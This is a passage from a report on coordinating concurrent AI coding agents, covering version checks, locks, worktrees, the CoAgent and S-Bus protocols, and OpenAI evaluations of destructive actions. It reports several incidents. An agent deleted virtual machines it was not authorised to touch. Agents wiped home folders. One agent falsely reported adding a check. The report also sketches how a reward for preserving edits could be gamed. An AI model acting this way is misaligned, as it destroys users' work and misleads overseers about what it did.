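Identifying the agent's damage in one run doesn't tell a company how often to expect it. For mishaps that involve an outside change, the rate per task is a product of three factors:

P(mishap) = P(relevant outside change) × P(agent acts on stale state, given the change) × P(harm, given that act)

The collision formula given earlier estimates the first factor. Suppose a relevant change occurs in 20% of tasks, the agent then acts on stale state 30% of the time, and 5% of those acts do harm. The rate is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3% of tasks.

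If each run independently has a chance p of a mishap, the number of runs that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Kind of test | Chance of a mishap per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 0.3% | About 1,000 |
| A relevant change injected every time | 1.5% | About 200 |
| Static sandbox | 0 | No number is enough |

Injecting the change raises the first factor from 0.2 to 1, so the test needs a fifth as many runs. The reduction is larger when changes are rarer. If only 1% of ordinary tasks had a relevant change, a tester would need about 20,000 of them to see a mishap, but still only 200 injected runs. In a static sandbox the first factor is zero, so even a million perfect runs would provide no evidence about how often these mishaps occur.

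One mishap shows that a problem exists, but measuring its rate takes many more. To get a standard error of about 10% of the rate, a tester needs around 100 mishaps, which takes about 6,700 injected runs or 33,000 ordinary ones. If 200 injected runs produce no mishaps, the rate given a change is probably below 1.5%. If changes occur in 20% of ordinary tasks and the injected changes resemble real ones, the rate for ordinary tasks is probably below 0.3%.

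The formula leaves out damage that an agent can cause without any outside change. For example, the agent stopped the backup because it was mistaken about who owned it, and it could have made the same mistake if nobody else had changed anything.

### Evidence from deployment and from tests

Field data on how often relevant changes occur are indirect. Xu and colleagues found that 40.2% of repositories had at least two agent pull requests open at the same time. The share of agent pull requests that overlapped with another rose from about 53% in repositories with fewer than six to about 90% in the busiest, so a single figure such as 20% would suit few projects. But an overlap doesn't mean that anything changed during a run. The conflict rates reported by Xu and colleagues and by Ogenrwot and Businge are a closer measure of relevance, but they too describe finished work. A company could measure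 how often relevant changes occur directly by logging which files each agent read and whether someone else changed one that mattered before the task ended.

Estimates of how often agents act on stale state come from tests, such as the question-answering experiment by Liu, Fang and Qian, in which the models had no reason to suspect a change. Agents in ordinary use might do better because they reread files for other reasons, or worse because their tasks are longer.

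The chance of harm depends about as much on the environment as on the agent. Kaya and colleagues gave agents risky tasks on nine database systems, then tried to recover the lost data using whatever each system keeps by default. No protected records were permanently lost in 432 trials on Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. On MySQL and SQLite, protected records were permanently lost in 15% of trials. Across models, the rate ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%.

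These figures are not estimates of the third factor, because the trials didn't involve outside changes and the models were small. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent had deleted only a backup copy of one table. The set-up also prevented MySQL from using its change log to rebuild the data, so the losses may look worse than they would in practice. Still, the results suggest a company can lower the chance of lasting harm without changing the agent. When Kaya and colleagues applied scripted mistakes to four database systems with the vendors' minimum backups in place, they recovered every protected record.

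Linking test results to real mishap rates would require measuring all three factors on the same kind of work. Huang and colleagues leave evaluating natural software development as a next step. Suppose a company logged 10,000 tasks and found a relevant outside change in 2,000 of them. If tests with injected changes gave a mishap rate of 1.5%, the company should expect about 30 mishaps in those 2,000 tasks. If reviewers found only ten, the tests might have overstated the danger, or the reviewers might have missed 20 lost updates. A log with the old and new value of every write would help them tell which.

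## Version checks, locks and separate workspaces

A log with old and new values helps people find a lost update after it has happened. A version check can prevent the loss, because it rejects a write if the target has changed since the writer last read it. Suppose the server that stores the settings file from the earlier example numbers each version:

1. At 9:00 the agent reads version 7, with timeout 30 and retries 3.
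2. At 9:05 the teammate changes retries to 5, which creates version 8.
3. At 9:10 the agent submits its copy, with timeout 60, on condition that the current version is still 7.
4. The server compares the numbers and refuses the write.
5. The agent reads version 8, changes the timeout in that copy and submits it on condition that the version is still 8.
6. The server saves version 9, with timeout 60 and retries 5.

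This rule is the core of optimistic concurrency control, in which writers reserve nothing and redo their work if someone else has saved first.

The server has to compare versions and save in one indivisible step, or another writer could save in between. The agent also has to respond properly to the refusal. If it fetches the new version number but resubmits its old copy, it erases the teammate's 5, as it would without a check.

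### Version checks in use

In HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use, a server can label each version of a document with an ETag. A program that wants to replace the document sends the label back in an If-Match line, and the server refuses the request if the label is out of date. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) dates this mechanism to 1999. Kubernetes, the cluster software in the earlier canary example, gives every object a `resourceVersion` and rejects an update that contains an old one. For many kinds of object this check is optional, and an update without a `resourceVersion` overwrites whatever is there.

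Ordinary files have no version number, so Claude Code and some other coding agents record a file's modification time or contents when they read it. Their editing tools will not edit the file if it has changed since then. An agent that overwrites the file with a shell command bypasses this check.

Automatic formatters cause false alarms. Many projects run a formatter, which rewrites code in a standard layout, whenever somebody saves a file. After the agent saves an edit, the formatter adjusts the spacing, and the tool rejects the agent's next edit because the file has changed, even though the code still does the same thing. An agent that makes ten edits to one file could have to reread it nine times, adding another copy to its context each time.

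Comparing a file's contents instead of its modification time avoids a false warning when the formatter saves identical text. The editing tool could also run the formatter itself and return the new text to the agent. Ignoring all layout changes would be riskier, since indentation affects what a Python program does. A tool could instead check only the passage the agent wants to replace, but it would miss that a teammate had renamed a variable ten lines above.

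### Locks that expire

With a version check, two writers may both do the work and one of them has to redo it. A lock avoids this by keeping other writers out until its holder releases it, so they have to wait. If the holder crashes, they could wait forever, so lock services usually let a lock expire unless the holder renews it. A slow agent can then lose its lock without noticing:

| Time | Agent | Teammate |
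|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Takes the lock for five minutes and reads the file | |
| 10:01 | Waits for an overloaded model to respond | |
| 10:05 | Loses the lock, which expires | |
| 10:06 | | Takes the lock and reads the file |
| 10:07 | | Saves a change |
| 10:08 | Gets the response and saves its old copy | |

The agent's context still contains the 10:00 message saying that it has the lock. Checking with the lock service again just before saving would help, but the lock could expire between the check and the save. A longer expiry time makes this less likely, but everyone has to wait longer for the lock after a crash.

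A fencing token prevents the late write. The lock service gives each new holder a higher number, for example 33 to the agent and 34 to the teammate, and every write must include the writer's number. The storage system records the highest number it has received and rejects any write with a lower one. After the teammate's save at 10:07, that number is 34, so the storage system rejects the agent's write at 10:08.

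Storage has to do this check because the lock service never receives the write. Storage must also receive the new holder's number before the late write arrives. If the teammate had read the file but not yet saved anything, storage would not have received the number 34, so it would accept the agent's late write, and the teammate's next save would erase it. Sending the number with reads as well as writes prevents this.

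### A folder for each agent

Agents can also avoid overwriting each other by working on separate copies. A Git worktree is an extra folder attached to the same repository, with its own files and usually its own branch. The subagents in Prejsnar's report could not have overwritten one another's files if each had used its own worktree.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that designers should treat many failures of multi-agent systems as concurrency problems. As evidence they cite CAID, a coding system that gives each agent its own worktree and checks the work when it merges the branches. A single agent scored 57.2%. CAID scored slightly lower, 55.5%, when its agents shared a workspace, and 63.3% when they had separate worktrees.

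Worktrees postpone conflicts until the merge, and the rates given earlier show that merge conflicts are common. A new worktree also starts from a commit, so it lacks the user's uncommitted work. All worktrees share one stash, where Git keeps changes that somebody has set aside, so one agent can restore or delete changes that another agent put there.

A worktree doesn't copy anything outside its folder, so two agents in separate worktrees may still use the same test database. If one of them empties a table, the other's tests fail. Developers can give each agent its own test database, but somebody eventually has to change the real one. Lyu and colleagues point out that agent software can't copy a live database or Kubernetes cluster, let an agent work on the copy and then merge the result back. Starting a virtual server or sending a customer an email takes effect immediately, whichever folder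 the agent is working in.

### What two agents lose at the merge

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents combine work done separately. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same version of an open-source project, each working in its own copy. The agents can exchange messages but can't see each other's files. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77.3% of the tasks, but every task has a combined solution that passes all the tests.

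Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a small trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on how the code would fit together. In one case, they divided the lines successfully but never discussed the parameter values that both features depended on. In another, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so. Its partner couldn't look at the code to confirm this, and the merged code contained no such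 check.

Later results suggest the gap has narrowed. CooperBench (2026), an unsigned results page, covers May 2026 runs in which two GPT-5.5 agents could also fetch each other's work through Git.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents, one of them the lead | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Both the model and the access to Git were new, so either could explain the improvement. The differences of about five points are also small, given that the tasks come from only 34 pools of related features.

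Without a lead, 56% of the pairs ended in a merge conflict, and in another 32% the two agents submitted identical changes. According to the page, the grader used only the first agent's changes after a conflict, so the second feature was missing, and identical changes were a failure in which both agents ended up with the same single feature. These explanations can't hold for every pair, because 51% passed, and at most 45% could have if every conflict had led to a failure. Some of the first agents had probably already added their partner's feature to their own work.

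The lead adds the other agent's changes to its own and reruns the tests, which improves the result but takes time. In the median run, the lead worked for another 2 minutes and 12 seconds after its partner finished. The pair therefore took longer than one agent working alone. The measured gap is slightly too small, because the single agent was slowed by busier computers. It is hard to justify a second agent on speed for tasks this small.

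### Why database methods fit agents badly

A version check protects one file or record at a time. Databases can protect a whole transaction, a group of reads and writes that belong together. The strongest common guarantee is serializability, which means the result must be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. Two classic methods provide it.

In two-phase locking, a transaction locks each item before reading or writing it and keeps its locks until it finishes. Several readers can share a lock, but a writer needs the item to itself. Under optimistic concurrency control, a transaction keeps its writes in a private copy. When it finishes, the database checks whether anything the transaction read has changed. If nothing has changed, the database applies all the writes. Otherwise, it discards them and the transaction starts again.

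Both methods work well when a transaction takes milliseconds. Yang and colleagues note that a model spends seconds or minutes on inference, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. An agent that holds its locks while the model generates a response blocks everyone else who needs the locked items, possibly for hours.

The agent also can't list the files it will need before it starts, so it has to take locks as it goes. If two agents each read most of a repository and then want to change files that the other has read, each waits for the other to release a lock. This is a deadlock, and the usual remedy is to cancel one agent's work.

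Starting again is cheap for a database and expensive for an agent. In the earlier model of collisions, relevant changes arrive at a rate of λ per hour, and a task of length Δ avoids them all with probability exp(−λΔ). If the software checks only at the end, the expected number of attempts is 1 / exp(−λΔ), so the expected total working time is

Δ · exp(λΔ)

With one relevant change every two hours, a ten-minute task needs 1.09 attempts on average, while a four-hour task needs 7.4, or about 30 hours of work. A database would need even more attempts, because it restarts a transaction after any change to the data it has read, including changes that don't affect the plan.

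Private copies don't suit work such as repairing a cluster. An agent, like a human engineer, has to apply a fix and see what happens before choosing the next step, so the software can't hold back the first fix until the agent has finished.

### How CoAgent repairs stale work

Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent around something that a database transaction can't do. A language model can judge whether a change affects its plan and then redo only the steps that depended on the old value. CoAgent sits between the agents and their tools, and its protocol works as follows:

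1. When the agents start, each one gets a rank. The final state should match what they would have produced by running one after another in that order.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and writes. A tool that changes something also saves what it will need to undo the change.
3. When an agent reads something, CoAgent includes the changes by lower-ranked agents so far and leaves out those by higher-ranked agents. It may use a saved copy, or it may temporarily undo the later-ranked changes.
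4. A write normally takes effect at once. If a higher-ranked agent has already changed the same item, CoAgent undoes that change where necessary and puts the writes in the right order.
5. If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the higher-ranked agent. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs the affected steps.
6. An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, waits until all lower-ranked agents have finished.
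7. The run ends when every agent has finished and has dealt with its notices.

The ranks are there to stop agents from correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other y to half of x. Working at the same time, they set both numbers to 4. If each then learned of the other's change and corrected its own result, both numbers would become 2, then 1, then 0.5, and so on. With ranks, the first agent sets x to 4 and isn't notified when y changes. The second learns that x is now 4, changes y to 2 and stops. Running the first agent and then the second gives the same result.

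Lyu and colleagues tested the protocol on the ten pairs of colliding tasks mentioned earlier. Half take place in WorkBench, a simulated office, and half in AIOpsLab, where agents repair faults on a live Kubernetes cluster. They ran each method ten times on each pair, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model. The table shows each method's speed and token use relative to running the two agents one after the other.

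| Method | Speed | Tokens | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | About the same | 87% of results were wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | More | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic, with restarts | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | Agents misjudged a notice in 5% of runs |

In the canary case, running the two agents one after the other took 50.2 seconds. Locking took 53.1 seconds and the optimistic method took 63.7, because both made the second agent start over. CoAgent notified the second agent when the first repaired the bad version. The second agent then corrected the canary with a single command, and the run took 32.8 seconds.

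Every pair collides here, so restarts may add more overhead than they would in ordinary use. Khan, in the study that reproduced the lost update in deer-flow, found much less overhead with an optimistic method: about 8% more tokens on one of three workloads and no clear difference on the others. Khan models each operation as one read, one period of generation and one write, so a restart discards less work than it would in a long task. Even in this study, locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

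CoAgent's guarantee depends on agents judging their notices correctly and on every action going through a tool that declares what it reads and writes. Agents judged their notices correctly in 95% of runs on tasks lasting about a minute, but notices helped much less in the longer coding tasks of SWE-Shift. If a teammate edits a file in an ordinary editor, or a scheduled job changes a database, the change bypasses CoAgent and no agent gets a notice. CoAgent therefore suits a group of agents under one system better than an office where people and older programs also make changes.

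The condition also rules out unrestricted use of a command line, because the software can't tell what an arbitrary command will read or change. Lyu and colleagues use a second agent to build suitable tools on request; this agent can read the system but not change it. Across 71 repair tasks it built 25 tools, and the agent that used them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a plain command line. Only one agent at a time did repairs, so the gain comes from better tools, not coordination.

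### A record of what each agent has read

S-Bus, a server that holds shared documents, requires less of the agents because it logs which version of each document it has sent to which agent. When an agent submits a change, S-Bus checks the versions of the target document and every other document the agent has read. If any of them has changed since S-Bus sent it to the agent, S-Bus rejects the write.

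In Khan's example, one agent reads version 3 of a database description, which specifies PostgreSQL, and starts writing a script for it. A second agent then changes the description to SQLite, another database system, and saves version 4. Nobody else has changed the script, so an ordinary If-Match check would accept the first agent's work. S-Bus refuses it, so the first agent has to reread the description and rewrite the script.

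S-Bus does this reliably for the reads in its log. In a test on planning data pipelines, none of 638 accepted writes relied on an outdated document, compared with 590 of 639 without the check. In a separate test, agents competed to write the same documents. S-Bus and two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, together refused 427,308 conflicting writes and lost no updates. S-Bus was no safer than the other two in that test, but its advantage is that agents don't have to declare what they have read.

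Khan reports that in the main workload, only 26.1% of an agent's references to shared documents in a given step came with a request that S-Bus could log in that step. For the rest, the agent relied on text already in its context. Keeping the log for a whole session raised coverage to 99.8% of the references that agents reported. A human reviewer judged 49% of such reported references false, and a language model judged 32% false, so Khan puts the true coverage below 70%. That correction seems mistaken, because false reports don't make S-Bus miss real reads. The more serious uncertainty is how many real reads the agents failed to report.

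Preventing stale reads also did not clearly improve the agents' work. When each agent wrote its own document, a language model judged all the results coherent, whether the agents had read current or outdated versions. When several agents wrote one document together, the model found contradictions in 100% of the results with S-Bus and 85.6% without it. S-Bus had kept every agent's contributions, including those that contradicted one another. Nobody has compared the model's judgements with a person's, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that a write can pass every version check and still make a document worse.

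### When the file is unchanged but the reason for the write is not

A version check on a file can't detect changes made elsewhere. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent reads `utils.py` and starts writing code in `main.py` that uses the function `f_A` from that file. Meanwhile, another agent renames `f_A` to `func_A`. `main.py` hasn't changed since the first agent read it, so a version check on it accepts the new code, which then fails because `f_A` no longer exists. The canary in the Kubernetes case was a new object, so it had no earlier version to check.

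S-Bus would catch the renamed function if the agent had read `utils.py` through it, but it would not prevent the deletion of `export_csv.py` described at the start. The agent had never read the teammate's new script, so the log would contain no version of it, and none of the files the agent had read had changed. Database researchers call such a new item a phantom, and Khan lists phantoms among the problems S-Bus permits.

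CoAgent could cover this case if its search tool were declared as reading the whole repository, because a new file would then count as a change to something the agent had read. But the agent would also get a notice about every other new file, and the teammate would have to make changes through CoAgent too. In an ordinary shared folder, the best protection is still to repeat the search immediately before deleting the file and keep a copy in case the teammate starts using it a second later.

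## Training and instructing models to respect others' changes

When a version check rejects an agent's write, the agent learns that a teammate has changed the file. It still has to choose whether to keep the change, undo it or ask about it. Developers influence that choice by training the model and giving it written instructions. OpenAI has described doing both for Codex, its coding agent.

### A simulated user who edits the code

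OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. It also warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, or a Git command that discards changes.

OpenAI responded by changing its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A "user model" made edits that conflicted with the agent's changes as it worked, and the agent earned a reward if it finished the attempt without reverting those edits. Because the agent was no longer the only one making changes, paying attention to others' edits helped it earn the reward.

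OpenAI doesn't explain how it combined this reward with the reward for completing the task. Suppose completing the task earns r and leaving the user's edit in place earns w. If the task can't succeed while the edit is there, the agent can earn only one of these, so it will learn to keep the edit if w is larger and to remove it if r is larger. Neither number depends on whether the user had a good reason for the edit. An agent could also earn w by leaving the user's lines in the file but writing the rest of the code so that they never run, unless the grader checks for that.

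### Scores before and after the training

OpenAI measured the effect with a destructive-actions evaluation, which tests whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) added a second test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long task and leave the user's in place. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

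| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Own changes perfectly reverted | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The scores for the last four models appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The scores for the first three come from OwnYourAI, a website that reproduces a table from the GPT-5.3-Codex card. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a commentary on that card, mentions a rise from 66% to 76%.

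That earlier rise is hard to explain. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex System Card* and *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, introduce the models' safety training with two examples, harmful tasks and prompt injections. User edits aren't among the examples, but OpenAI may already have been training on them. The later jump from 0.76 to 0.88 may have come from training, from new instructions in Codex's command-line program telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user, or both. OpenAI reports no score for the training alone.

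GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the first test but worse on both measures of the second. An agent can often leave a user's edit alone by changing as little as possible. But to undo its own work, an agent has to delete something, so it must know which changes are its own. Prejsnar's agent had the same problem when it discarded the user's uncommitted work while cleaning up after its subagents.

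OpenAI trained its later models on this second task, and their scores rose. The cards don't specify whether the scores are shares of runs, but if they are, GPT-5.5 still lost some of the user's work in 43% of runs. OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue the same real internal coding sessions, with simulated tool responses. GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work were its own, despite its higher test scores. Nearly all the misbehaviour in that comparison was minor.

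### What the cards leave out

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds a stricter combined score, which also requires the agent to complete the task correctly. An agent that did nothing would get full marks for avoidance but a combined score of zero. The last column of the table divides the combined score by the avoidance score.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task | Share of careful runs that succeeded |
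|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

About half of the runs that preserved the user's changes therefore failed the task. OpenAI calls the tasks challenging, so many of these runs might have failed even without the edits. Running the same tasks with no user edits would show how much the edits contributed to the failures, but the card doesn't include that comparison.

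GPT-5.6 Sol's lower avoidance score may partly reflect a change in instructions. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting that urged caution, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without it. The card doesn't specify whether GPT-5.5 had the extra prompting in this comparison. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.90 to 0.88 between the two cards, perhaps because OpenAI tested a newer version of the model or changed the test.

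The cards also don't give the number of tasks. With 100 tasks per model, the difference between 0.88 and 0.83 could easily be chance, but with 1,000 it almost certainly wouldn't be. OpenAI doesn't describe what the simulated user edits, when it edits, whether it announces the edits or whether they are ever mistaken. It is also unclear how closely the test resembles the training. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI warns that its prompt-injection tests use part of the training data, but it doesn't say whether the destructive-actions evaluation does too.

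All these scores are for OpenAI's models, and the cards don't include the tasks, so the scores can't be compared with results for Claude or Gemini. The nearest comparison across companies is SWE-Shift, but many of the failures there were unrelated to overwriting someone's work.

### The files that GPT-5.6 deleted

GPT-5.6 became known for deleting things, but the published incidents don't appear to involve changes made by other people or programs. In one case from internal use, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed worktrees, and later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

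OpenAI doesn't describe anyone moving or renaming a machine during the task. If all six machines belonged to the user, the agent simply overreached. If the other three belonged to someone else, it was mistaken about who owned them.

Other users lost their home folders, which hold their personal files. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, this happened in a handful of cases when people ran the model with full access and no sandbox. The model mishandled `$HOME`, the variable that holds the folder's location, and deleted the whole folder. Checking for other people's changes wouldn't have prevented these deletions.

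The destructive-actions evaluation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, involves outside changes. In a related test, a second model read only the agent's reasoning and tried to detect when the agent was mishandling the user's edits. Mishandling was easier to detect with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 because Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more openly. OpenAI notes that Sol did not necessarily make such plans more often.

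OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, Sol, in simulated workplaces. Without a policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. Neither model took any when given the policy. The tasks included ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, which can lead a model to misjudge who owns something. But OpenAI doesn't mention anyone else making changes, so Astra's better result isn't evidence that it handles outside changes better.

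### When to stop and ask

Codex's written instructions also cover other people's changes. The version for GPT-5.2-Codex tells the agent never to revert existing changes it didn't make unless the user asks. The agent should ignore such changes in unrelated files and work with them in files it has recently touched. But if it notices unexpected changes while working, it should stop immediately and ask the user what to do. Another version tells it to stop only if the change conflicts with its task. The prompting described in the GPT-5.3-Codex card also concerns only conflicting edits.

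The cost of needless stops probably explains the difference. Let p be the chance that continuing does damage, L the time needed to repair it and c the time lost by stopping. Stopping saves time on average if

p × L > c

If an answer takes ten minutes to arrive and the damage would take three hours to repair, stopping to ask is worthwhile when the probability of damage, p, is above about 5.6%. If the agent has saved a copy that takes five minutes to restore, stopping to ask takes longer than repairing the damage would.

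Under the stricter rule, the formatter described earlier would make the agent repeatedly stop to ask the user. If each answer took ten minutes, nine stops over one file would take an hour and a half. The user would probably also start approving every request without reading it. OpenAI treats unnecessary requests for confirmation as a fault, and the GPT-5.6 card lists a test for them.

The narrower rule avoids these stops but requires the agent to recognise a conflict. In the deletion example, the agent might notice the teammate's new sales report, take it for an unrelated file and delete `export_csv.py`, whereas under the stricter rule it would have stopped.

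OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model, when working in Codex, can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, so that asking causes less delay. If nobody replies, it makes a sensible assumption where appropriate, but it waits for an answer before making consequential decisions.

Both rules apply only after the agent notices a change. Codex's instructions for the general GPT-5.2 model tell it not to waste tokens rereading a file after editing it, because a failed edit would produce an error. But the agent would get no such error if its edit succeeded and a teammate changed another part of the file a minute later.

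### One edit and four responses

Training a model to leave others' edits alone can conflict with the goal of correcting mistaken ones. SWE-Touch counts a run as solved only if the agent overcomes the user's mistaken edit, while SWE-Shift requires it to preserve valid work. GPT 5.5 still did well on both OpenAI's test and SWE-Touch. The model may be good at telling mistaken edits from valid ones, or OpenAI's test may not count correcting a few faulty lines as reverting.

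Suppose a shop wants every customer with an unpaid bill to get one reminder email, but some are getting two. The agent has to fix the function that sends them. While it works, new uncommitted lines appear in the function that skip all customers in Germany. Someone has also corrected a spelling mistake in the email. The agent could respond in four ways:

- **Keep:** It fixes the duplicate emails and leaves both edits in place.
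- **Revert:** It restores the last committed version of the file, then fixes the duplicates.
- **Merge:** It keeps the spelling correction, removes the rule about Germany and fixes the duplicates.
- **Ask:** It fixes the duplicates, leaves both edits in place and asks whether the rule should stay.

The table shows how the three approaches would probably treat each response. It assumes that the tests include a German customer who should get a reminder, except in the last column, where somebody with authority has approved the new rule.

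| Response | OpenAI's reward for not reverting | SWE-Touch | SWE-Shift, rule approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Earned | Fails | Passes |
| Revert | Lost | Passes | Fails |
| Merge | Probably lost | Passes | Fails |
| Ask | Earned while waiting | Depends on the answer | Passes if the user confirms the rule |

How an agent should handle uncommitted changes depends first on who made them. It can remove changes left over from its own failed attempt. Git doesn't record an author for uncommitted changes, so the agent needs a log of its own writes, like the one CLEO keeps for designers. Any change missing from that log came from someone or something else. Codex's instructions attribute existing changes to the user, although a formatter or another agent could have made them.

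What the agent should do also depends on the author's authority. If the author is responsible for deciding who gets reminders, the new rule replaces part of the original request, and the agent should keep it. The shop may have a legal reason the agent doesn't know about. If the author is a colleague with no say over reminders, the original request still stands, but the agent should usually report the conflict instead of quietly removing the colleague's work.

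What the agent can safely do while it waits depends on what can be undone. Restoring the committed version might destroy the only copy of both edits, so the agent should save a copy before changing either. It should also leave the rule in place until someone answers, because the shop can send a late reminder tomorrow but can't take back one it has already sent. If the rule were sending extra emails instead, the agent should stop them while it asks.

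The user in SWE-Touch normally has authority over the code and insists that the edit is right. In a real project, an agent that removed the edit anyway would be overriding the person it works for. The agent would do better to show the user the failing test, propose a correction, and apply it once the user agrees. If the user can't be reached, the agent could put the correction on a separate branch and leave the user's files alone. A version of SWE-Touch could reward this behavior if its simulated user sometimes had a good reason for the edit, and withdrew a mistaken edit after seeing the evidence.
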